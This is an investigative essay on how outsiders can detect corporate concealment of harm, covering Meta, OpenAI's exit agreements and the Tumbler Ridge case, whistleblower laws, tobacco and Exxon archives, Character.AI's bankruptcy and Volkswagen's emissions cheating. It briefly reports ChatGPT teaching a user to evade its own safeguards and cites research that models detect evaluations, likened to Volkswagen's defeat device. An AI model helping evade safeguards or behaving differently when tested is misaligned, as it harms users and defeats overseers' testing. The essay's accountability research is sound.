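The definitions also differ, since Meta counts only what breaks its rules, while a teenager may feel bullied by a joke the rules allow. Unwanted advances often arrive in private messages, which a count of views on posts misses. The survey has weaknesses too, because people misremember when things happened, and those with a bad experience may be more likely to answer.

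The gap therefore doesn't prove that Meta's published figure was false. The stronger charge is that Meta gave a figure about views to people who wanted to know how often users were hurt, while it held a survey that measured this more directly. Meta replied that it works on both measures, and that such surveys had led it to add features like warnings on hurtful comments. If so, the surveys helped reduce harm, but the public still had only the smaller number. The judge in New Mexico later found Meta's prevalence reports insufficient to inform users.

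Chatbot developers can also choose whether to report a problem by message or by user. In October 2025 OpenAI did both, estimating that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT made matters worse, but a reader who saw only the first might badly underestimate how many people were in danger.

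Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher on Meta's virtual reality products, told senators in September 2025 that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. He said that in one interview in Germany, a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother, who was under ten, and that a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

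That could explain why the recording had to be deleted, but it would not explain the loss of an anonymous note that the incident had happened. Checking whether such a note survived would test Meta's account better than counting the studies. Meta has also contested Sattizahn's evidence, partly on grounds of privilege.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Employees who broke this non-disparagement clause, or refused to sign, could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. For many, this was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 and refused to sign, said his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

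Altman said that he had not known OpenAI was threatening to take people's equity, and that it had never done so. Vox then published company papers, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take it. His signature is good evidence that the papers reached him, but weaker evidence that he had read the clause. Nobody seems to have contradicted his claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

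OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. It later told senators that it had voided them for all current and former employees, had notified people in May and again in July, and had a handbook that allowed reports to any government agency. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that earlier agreements had broken federal law. According to Senator Warren's office, they alleged that the contracts made no exception for reporting securities violations, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The alleged consent requirement is the most serious because it would have let OpenAI block a report that nobody else knew about.

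The withdrawal was a real change, and former employees have criticised OpenAI freely since. Before it, silence from former employees was poor evidence that they had nothing to report. However, confidentiality agreements are separate, and companies normally keep them in force. A former employee may now be free to call a safety test rushed but not to publish its results.

According to the senator's letter, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company.

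### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police. The sources for the rest of the story vary widely in reliability.

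| What happened | Basis |
|---|---|
| In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and the company banned it | OpenAI's own statement |
| About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, and management decided against it | Wall Street Journal report |
| The global affairs team blocked a recommendation to alert police | Allegation in lawsuits, which OpenAI denies |
| The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT | OpenAI's statement, which adds that it learned of this only after the shooting |

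OpenAI's defence is that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which The Decoder, summarising the Journal's report, quotes as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff at one meeting wanted the company to alert the authorities to more than the 15 to 30 cases it typically referred each year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

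The privacy argument deserves weight because many of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users write violent fiction or vent anger, and a low threshold would send armed police to the homes of harmless people. But the automated filter had flagged this conversation, and about a dozen people had seen it, some of whom wanted to act. OpenAI also could not know what the police knew. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* reports that officers had earlier seized firearms from Van Rootselaar over mental health concerns. A referral would have let them connect the conversation to the seizure, although nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack.

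Wrongly deciding not to call the police is a failure to reduce a danger, but it is not by itself perception management. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation closer to perception management, that Chris Lehane's global affairs team overruled the people who wanted to alert police. If the team did so to protect the company's image, that would be strong evidence of bad faith. The evidence would be much weaker if the team was asked only about Canadian law or relations with the government. The written recommendation and the reply to it would probably show the reason. Lawyers have many chances to obtain these documents, because 30 new suits were filed in September in addition to seven in April (The New York Times, 2026).

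OpenAI's public statements fit what is known so far. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it wrote that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, which is the threshold it says it applied in June. Readers could not have known from this how few cases met the threshold.

After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police details of the account. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the Canadian government it would have reported the account under its new referral rules. In effect, the company conceded that the old rules had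 been too narrow.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the later procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and its reviewers may find such a risk even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

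The new threshold is worded much like the old one, so most of the change must be in how reviewers apply it, which outsiders cannot see. The simplest evidence that OpenAI's practice had changed would be a current number of referrals to compare with the earlier 15 to 30 a year, but the policy doesn't include one. OpenAI also says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. This safeguard either failed or did not exist in 2025.

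In September a Mother Jones journalist published some of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The conversations therefore raise the question of what ChatGPT did for a dangerous user, which is separate from the employees' disclosures about what OpenAI did about her.

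### The people who read disturbing chats

The Tumbler Ridge conversations at least reached human readers. The Pulitzer Center's late-2026 report *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that many others may not, or not in time. It describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. One former member, whom the report calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

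If this is accurate, it is directly relevant to OpenAI's claim in its April policy that trained staff assess an account or conversation when the systems flag it. The claim would be misleading if a large share of flagged conversations waited for weeks or went unread. It could still be true if the systems flag few conversations and the team's millions of messages are a wider pool that it searches for other purposes. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the number of flags, the share that a person reads, and the median wait. An employee could disclose the same figures without revealing anything about a user.

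A small team is also weak evidence of indifference when software does most of the sorting. But the company decides how many people to hire, and if managers knew about a backlog and left it alone for months, that would count against the company.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when some users were slipping into delusions, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. This supports OpenAI's claim that it did not know the scale of the problem then, but it also means the company had not looked. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes leaked documents about people who read users' prompts to improve the models. Their work has a different purpose from safety review, so they should not be counted as extra safety staff, but it shows that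 OpenAI can arrange for people to read private chats when it has a reason to.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Several new laws protect AI workers who report dangers, but they differ greatly in which dangers count.

| Law | Status | Does it cover ordinary harm to users? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Rarely |
| EU whistleblower rules, extended to the AI Act | In force since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the harm involves a breach of the Act |
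| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower section of its own, but an older state law may help |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in the US Congress | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific |

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing employees who report dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to act. It protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological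 weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

A thousand separate suicides would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because they are not a single incident. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it addresses perception management directly only for that kind of harm. An employee who knows that a company is lying about teenagers' safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. False advertising is illegal, so reporting the lie should qualify. An employee who reports a harm that the company hasn't lied about, and that breaks no other law, may have no protection.

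The EU's broader rules protect workers, former workers and contractors who reasonably believe that what they report is true, and require the employer to prove that a dismissal had another cause. Workers may also go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act prohibits systems that use manipulation, or exploit a person's age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death. But an employee in San Francisco may find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

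In New York, section 740 of the Labor Law protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the company has broken no law. The federal bill, in similar language, would protect workers who report violations of federal law or failures to respond properly to such dangers from AI. It would also stop companies from using contracts or forced arbitration to remove that protection.

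Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would have done little to help an OpenAI employee who disagreed with the June 2025 decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, because eight deaths fall far below its threshold. The federal bill might have protected an employee who reported the decision to a regulator. Neither would clearly protect someone who gave the conversations to a newspaper.

### How reliable insiders are

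An employee sees only part of a company. A researcher may know that a manager stopped a study but not that another team was already running a better one. The Tumbler Ridge staff who wanted to call the police knew what the user had written, while the lawyers may have known how earlier referrals had turned out. It helps to ask what the insider's job was, which meetings they attended, and who else would have received the same document.

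A disclosure from someone with a grievance needs checking, but the grievance is a poor reason to dismiss it. People whom a company has fired or ignored have a motive to exaggerate, but they are also often the ones who raised the alarm. Brown & Williamson's dossier on Wigand contained little relevant to whether nicotine was addictive. A grudge matters most when the claim depends on the person's memory, and least when it depends on a dated document that the company accepts as genuine.

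Anonymous sources are harder to assess because readers cannot weigh their motives or position. Five unnamed people may have seen the same event independently, or may all have heard about it from one colleague. A reporter can help by explaining how each person learned of the event. Reporters have leanings too. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* admits that a journalist is naturally sympathetic to insiders who warn of problems that have not happened yet.

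Resignations alone prove little. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that three leaders in safety and related work left OpenAI within a short time in 2026, while the company was reorganising that work, but acknowledges that any one exit could be normal turnover.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. She gave her name and a specific reason, which makes her a credible critic. But OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, so her departure is evidence that she disagreed with a public decision and doesn't reveal a hidden harm.

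## Archives of company documents and past statements

In 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a set of the papers that Merrell Williams had copied from Brown & Williamson. He gave it to the university's library so that other researchers could read papers that might otherwise have stayed with a few journalists and lawyers. Tobacco companies sued, and *The move to open* recounts that the university won a judgment in favour of the public's right to know. After that, people could read what the company's lawyers and scientists had written without relying on Williams or a reporter's choice of quotations.

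### How the tobacco files became public

The archive grew mainly out of a lawsuit that Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross brought against the major cigarette makers in 1994. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception to about 39,000 documents that the companies had called privileged. The companies settled in May 1998, shortly before the jury was due to decide. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, made them release millions of pages as part of the deal. They had to set up two depositories, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England, and keep them open to the public for ten years, according to *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*.

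In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the industry. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* explains that the agreement required the companies to put the documents on the internet and keep adding to them until 2010. Judge Kessler's 2006 fraud ruling extended this requirement to 2021. Japan Tobacco was not a party to the agreement, and the same paper lists the resulting lack of transparency as one of the company's advantages over its rivals.

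British American Tobacco ran the Guildford depository itself. In *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, Glantz recalls that a tobacco company spied on researchers there. UCSF opened its online library in 2002, so readers no longer had to work on a company's premises. The library held 17,508,831 documents in December 2022, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023), and it now also covers drugs, chemicals, food and fossil fuels. The opioid archive alone, a joint project with Johns Hopkins University, has more than 6 million documents, according to Kate Tasker's review of the library's work in 2025.

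### Searching the files and checking them

A search for "nicotine" in such a collection returns too many documents to read, and a search for a project's official name may miss most of what staff wrote about it. Researchers therefore use snowball sampling, in which they start with broad terms and add new ones from the documents they find. For *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe*, researchers began with words such as "snus" and learned the names of internal projects, including Penzance, Lotus and Denver. They then searched for those names, company committees and key staff.

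They also looked at documents with neighbouring Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on pages they hand over in a lawsuit. Neighbouring pages often come from the same file, so this can turn up a reply that uses none of the search terms. The researchers narrowed more than 15,000 documents to about 416. Another team might have made a different selection, but it can check this one because the rejected documents are still in the library. Readers of a complaint that quotes sealed documents can't check what was left out.

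A genuine memo can still be wrong, so researchers compare it with records from outside the company. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how Lee and Collin compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures for China with official records of legal imports. The company had sold far more cigarettes there than were legally imported. In its files, the company called the difference "transit" trade, a code word for smuggling.

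*It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* studies Philip Morris's programmes to help smokers quit. The researchers checked the websites of groups that had received the company's money for signs that the programmes had taken place. They also used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see how the company had changed its advice to smokers. Both checks would work on AI developers today.

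The tobacco archive is large but incomplete. Companies destroyed documents, which is why *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its findings as a conservative account of what the industry did. Companies also withheld some documents as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* lists drafts of presentations to a scientific committee among the missing items. It adds that the written record alone cannot prove that the companies' presentations changed the committee's conclusions.

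The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2024) reports that 1,209 publications had cited its documents by the end of 2024. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2026, uses the documents to compare industries. Wittenberg (*Paper tells how industries ‘shape the narrative’ on health threats*, 2026) reports that Chartres and colleagues concluded that chemical and fossil fuel companies followed the tobacco industry's blueprint. The researchers also criticise the Trump administration's commission on chronic disease for failing to push for regulation of harmful pesticides.

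The comparison across industries is the paper's main contribution, and only a shared archive makes it practical. But companies can arrive at similar tactics independently, because anyone accused of causing harm has reason to question the evidence. Shared consultants, or a memo that cites the tobacco companies as a model, would be better evidence of copying. The library also over-represents companies that have faced lawsuits, so it cannot show how common such conduct is among all companies. Its documents usually arrive years late, so they are better evidence of an old pattern than of what influenced a commission in 2026.

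### ExxonMobil's private and public statements

An archive of internal papers allows a more systematic comparison than a lawyer's selection of damaging quotations. The best-known example concerns ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. The company accused the journalists of cherry-picking, posted documents on its website and invited the public to read them all and decide.

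Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, published in 2017. They collected 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements in the *New York Times* that look like opinion articles. The sample included the internal papers that the company had posted in its defence.

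Supran and Oreskes then read each document for its position on whether climate change is real and human-caused, whether it is serious and whether it can be solved. On the first question, they sorted the documents by whether each one acknowledged human-caused warming, doubted it, did both or took no position. Scientists in 1980 had good reasons to be unsure, so they allowed for doubt that was reasonable at the time. Otherwise, they would have counted ordinary scientific caution as denial.

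Among the ExxonMobil documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

The company's scientists published much of its climate research in journals, so the company had not hidden it in the usual sense. But it gave newspaper readers a different account from the one it gave specialists. Someone looking only for unpublished studies would have missed this difference.

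ExxonMobil called the study inaccurate and said activists had paid for it. One of the funders was the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had also supported journalism critical of the company. ExxonMobil then commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a standard textbook on this kind of analysis, and in 2020 one of its vice-presidents used her criticisms in a published comment. Her most important criticism was that the sample was selective. The advertorials came from a collection compiled by an environmental campaign. Most of those from before the merger were Mobil's, while most of the research was Exxon's. If she was right, the contradiction might be between Mobil's advertorials and Exxon's research rather than within one company.

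This was a good objection, and answering it required more documents. In an addendum the same year, Supran and Oreskes analysed further advertisements and found that the result held. They also reported that Mobil knew about mainstream climate science in the 1980s, and that Exxon had publicly promoted doubt under its own name. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The merged company's own advertisements, such as "Unsettled Science" in 2000, were already hard to explain as a conflict between what two separate firms had said.

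The internal papers are only those that the company released or others obtained, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest. Supran and Oreskes judged the documents themselves and could not do so blind, because advertisements are easy to recognise. But a few disputed labels could not explain a gap between 80% and 12%.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all the available forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were consistent with that warming. The average forecast was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade.

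The study also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. For instance, if the forecast was 0.25°C of warming per decade and the actual warming was 0.20°C, the error is a quarter of the actual warming and the score is roughly 75%. The company's forecasts averaged 72%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

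The evidence that Exxon knew is that its scientists made these forecasts, gave them to managers and had no better ones pointing the other way. The forecasts' later accuracy does not prove what Exxon knew, because nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast for 2010 would come true, and a wrong forecast could have been just as sincere. But the accuracy does make it hard to argue that the company had reasonably dismissed its own scientists' work as poor.

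ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and it has often cited its 2019 victory in a New York fraud case. That case was about what the company had told investors about the future cost of climate rules. The judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. Neither the ruling nor the two studies is a court finding that ExxonMobil deceived the public about the science.

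### What Meta's settlement keeps private

Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 opens the company's files to an auditor, but apparently not to the public. Bansal and Hendrix describe the deal's "Accountability" section, which requires Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices to agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can question staff, examine systems, and read raw data and "internal documents and communications" as far as needed to judge whether Meta is carrying out the terms.

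The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee, so Meta cannot simply keep a bad result to itself. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. Otherwise, the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Fortune (2026) reports that the checks last five years, half as long as the payments.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit group of people who have worked on platform safety, welcomed the independent check but said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unlikely to see the data. Staff may speak more freely to an auditor if the notes stay confidential, and the raw data concern teenagers, but a report could give the results without names.

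Neither Bansal and Hendrix nor the California Attorney General's Office lists any duty to publish the internal documents that the states obtained. Such duties continued after the cigarette cases. According to Glantz, in *DOJ spying on Congress’ viewing of Epstein files echos tobacco company spying*, the states that settled with the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs have supplied its internal files to the UCSF library, which now holds 4.9 million of them. They include memos, emails and focus group reports on flavours.

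An auditor can find out whether Meta's time limits work in 2027, which no one could learn from old emails. A public archive would let outsiders compare what Meta's staff knew in 2019 with what the company was saying then, and researchers could use it to study new questions for decades. The states got an auditor but seem to have given up a public archive, at least for documents that no court has unsealed.

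### AI records that outsiders can save now

AI developers have already made the public statements needed for an ExxonMobil-style comparison, in hundreds of executive interviews and in company blog posts, testimony and policies. The available private statements come mostly from court exhibits, such as those in *Musk v. Altman*, and leaked messages. Anyone can download unsealed exhibits, and CourtListener, a free website, keeps copies of many federal filings. But lawyers chose these exhibits, so treating them as a fair sample of a company's private views would repeat the selection problem that ExxonMobil complained about.

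System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, describe the tests the developer ran and usually some of the failures. Like a developer's other published research, they are dated evidence of what it knew. However, a card contains only what the developer chose to include, and the developer can replace the file without changing its web address. Saving a copy on the day of release, with the date and a digital fingerprint of the file, prevents arguments about the card's original contents.

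Safety policies set out what a company has promised to do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for severe risks, and removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Compared with the 2023 version, this looks like a retreat from a known danger. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Outsiders can test that explanation by asking what those investigations found.

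California's SB 53 makes it easier to compare versions of a large developer's safety framework by requiring the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The requirement covers only frameworks for catastrophic risks, so companies can still change marketing pages and rules about conversations with distressed users without announcing it. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI (Kentucky Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the company's description of its product as a way to "connect, learn, and tell stories", and a footnote gives 4 November 2025 as the date the state's lawyers last viewed the page. Even with this date, readers would need a saved copy to check the wording after the company rewrites the page.

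### OpenAI's successive rules on suicide

The most prominent use of dated AI policies so far is in the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. In an amended complaint that October, they compared versions of the company's instructions and alleged that it had weakened its protections on purpose.

| Date | OpenAI's instructions on suicide and self-harm |
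|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, for example by answering "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Do not encourage self-harm; let users feel heard, point them to help, and do not quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; according to the complaint, suicide is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

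OpenAI published the first edition of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o. The family argues that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with an instruction to keep talking in order to keep users engaged. They note that the last change came two months before Adam died.

OpenAI denies causing his death. It said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it, and that he had broken the company's terms, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards. It has also said that teenagers' wellbeing is a top priority and that it keeps strengthening its protections. These replies mostly concern who or what caused the death, rather than why the company changed the rules.

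The change itself has a reasonable defence. A person who confides suicidal thoughts and receives "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. Crisis line workers learn to listen and keep the caller talking. On this view, the 2024 text was an improvement, provided the model also recognised danger, refused to discuss methods and brought in a human. The family's strongest point is probably that a chatbot may follow the instruction to stay in the conversation far more reliably than it takes those other steps.

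Part of the apparent change may also come from comparing documents with different purposes. The 2022 text guided the people who rated the model's answers during training, and it dealt with content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The 2024 text covers users who are themselves in distress. A fairer comparison would use the instructions that applied to the same kind of conversation at each date, including any that OpenAI did not publish.

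Because OpenAI published these rules, their sequence alone cannot show that the company hid anything. It shows what the company said and part of what it did, but not what it knew. Evidence of that could be a test from before May 2024 showing that long conversations about suicide went badly, or an email giving engagement as the reason for the new wording. If legal discovery produces such a document, the dated rules will show which public statement to compare it with.

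### Models that nobody outside can test again

A written rule is also poor evidence of how a model behaved. The direct test of whether the 2024 instructions made ChatGPT more dangerous would be to hold the same conversations with the versions from before and after the change. Outsiders can no longer do this in ChatGPT, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it in February 2026. Even while the model was available, OpenAI updated it several times under the same name.

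To reconstruct the version of ChatGPT that someone used on a given day, a developer would have to save the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) together with its standing instructions, filters, stored memories of earlier chats, and the settings that control how much the answers vary. ChatGPT's answers depended on all of these, so an expert who ran the old weights without the rest would be testing a different product.

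Developers usually retire models for legitimate reasons. Old models use computing power that newer ones need, and it would be absurd to keep a dangerous one in service so that researchers can study it. Storing the weights privately avoids both problems. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. The promise does not give outside investigators access, but a court could still order a test. Models with published weights are easier to study because anyone who kept a copy can run them.

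If no copy of a model survives, researchers must rely on answers that people recorded at the time. These records can prove that the model gave a particular answer, but not how often, unless someone asked it the same question many times.

### Records when a developer fails

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, and some AI companies fail. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to a court notice (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of its users' data, according to Giella (*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

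Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the data include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to children. It also cites a TechCrunch list that includes internal risk scores for some accounts. Those scores could be more useful than the chats in a dispute about concealment, because a dated score would show what the company's systems had detected about a user. Investigators could then ask whether any employee saw it.

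The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, including the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

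Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service, and chat histories will move with it so that people can keep using their accounts. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. North Carolina says the buyer was formed the day before Character.AI first selected it and has not disclosed its owners, so outsiders have little basis for judging how it will treat the records.

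Leaving the children's data out of the sale protects their privacy, but those records matter most to claims about harm to children. If the company deletes them afterward, nobody will be able to count how often its chatbots encouraged self-harm among its youngest users. Bankruptcy does not end a company's duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits, but a buyer that is not a party to those lawsuits may have no such duty unless the judge imposes one.

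The models raise the same conflict. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the states want the sale to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on them. The states cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built from improperly collected information. Destroying the models would stop anyone from profiting from children's conversations, but it would also end testing of the models. The judge could instead have a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy of the models and the children's records, open only to courts and approved experts.

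Jones also notes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records that largely identify where each model's training data came from and what users had consented to. These records could help settle Kentucky's allegation that the company used children's disclosures to improve its model and concealed it.

Old versions of a privacy policy are also evidence. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked Character.AI to put earlier versions on the record and explain how it had told users about changes. A court compared past versions in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Its ruling, in Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*, found that every version since 2007 had warned customers that a sale of the company's assets could include their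 information. The company added an explicit reference to bankruptcy in 2022. The consistent warning made it harder to argue that 23andMe had promised never to sell the data, although the ruling notes that customers did not have to read it.

The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman in the Character.AI case on 18 November, to advise the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy. The judge would have to order separately that the records be preserved as evidence.

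## Tests and audits run from outside the company

Outsiders can test a product themselves while it is on sale, without needing a leak or a court order. After a developer withdraws a model, they have to rely on whatever records survive. The best-known success of outside testing came from a university team that tested three diesel cars it had rented or borrowed.

### Volkswagen on the road

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. Diesels in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and the group, which did not suspect fraud, hoped to show that cars built for stricter American limits did better.

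The engineers put a portable gas analyser in each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove around California, taking one car to Seattle and back. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. The engineers reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount on the road and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, so a faulty analyser was an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory.

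The engineers did not accuse anyone of cheating, which their data could not have proved. A technical fault or unusual driving conditions might have caused the gap, and Volkswagen gave regulators these explanations for more than a year. In December 2014 the company recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board tested updated cars the following May and found little improvement. The board varied its laboratory tests to find what triggered the difference, and none of the company's explanations fitted the results.

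The board and the US Environmental Protection Agency then made clear they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels for sale until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected official tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software did this using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and air pressure. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

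The road test found the discrepancy, but only officials who could block sales got Volkswagen to explain it. The test worked because the law set a numerical limit, anyone could rent the cars, and Volkswagen controlled neither the analyser nor the route.

### The same steps for a chatbot

Anyone can get a ChatGPT account, so outsiders can test it. No law sets a permitted rate of harmful answers, but testers can check whether a developer keeps its own promises. OpenAI says it has committed to alerting parents within an hour if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be at risk, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). An outsider can check this by linking a parent account to a teenager's account, sending messages that suggest the teenager is at risk, and timing the alert.

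Independent measurement is harder because a chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can see every test question and which account sent it. The developer could treat suspected testers differently, as Volkswagen's software treated cars differently during emissions tests. A model may also behave differently in tests even if nobody planned it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones. Testers can reduce both problems by writing the way ordinary users do and keeping some prompts unpublished.

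A test starts with a simulated user. The Center for Countering Digital Hate created three 13-year-old characters for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, basing them on studies of severe harms that teenagers face online. A fixed age and backstory keep different testers' messages comparable, though adults may write more explicitly than a frightened teenager would.

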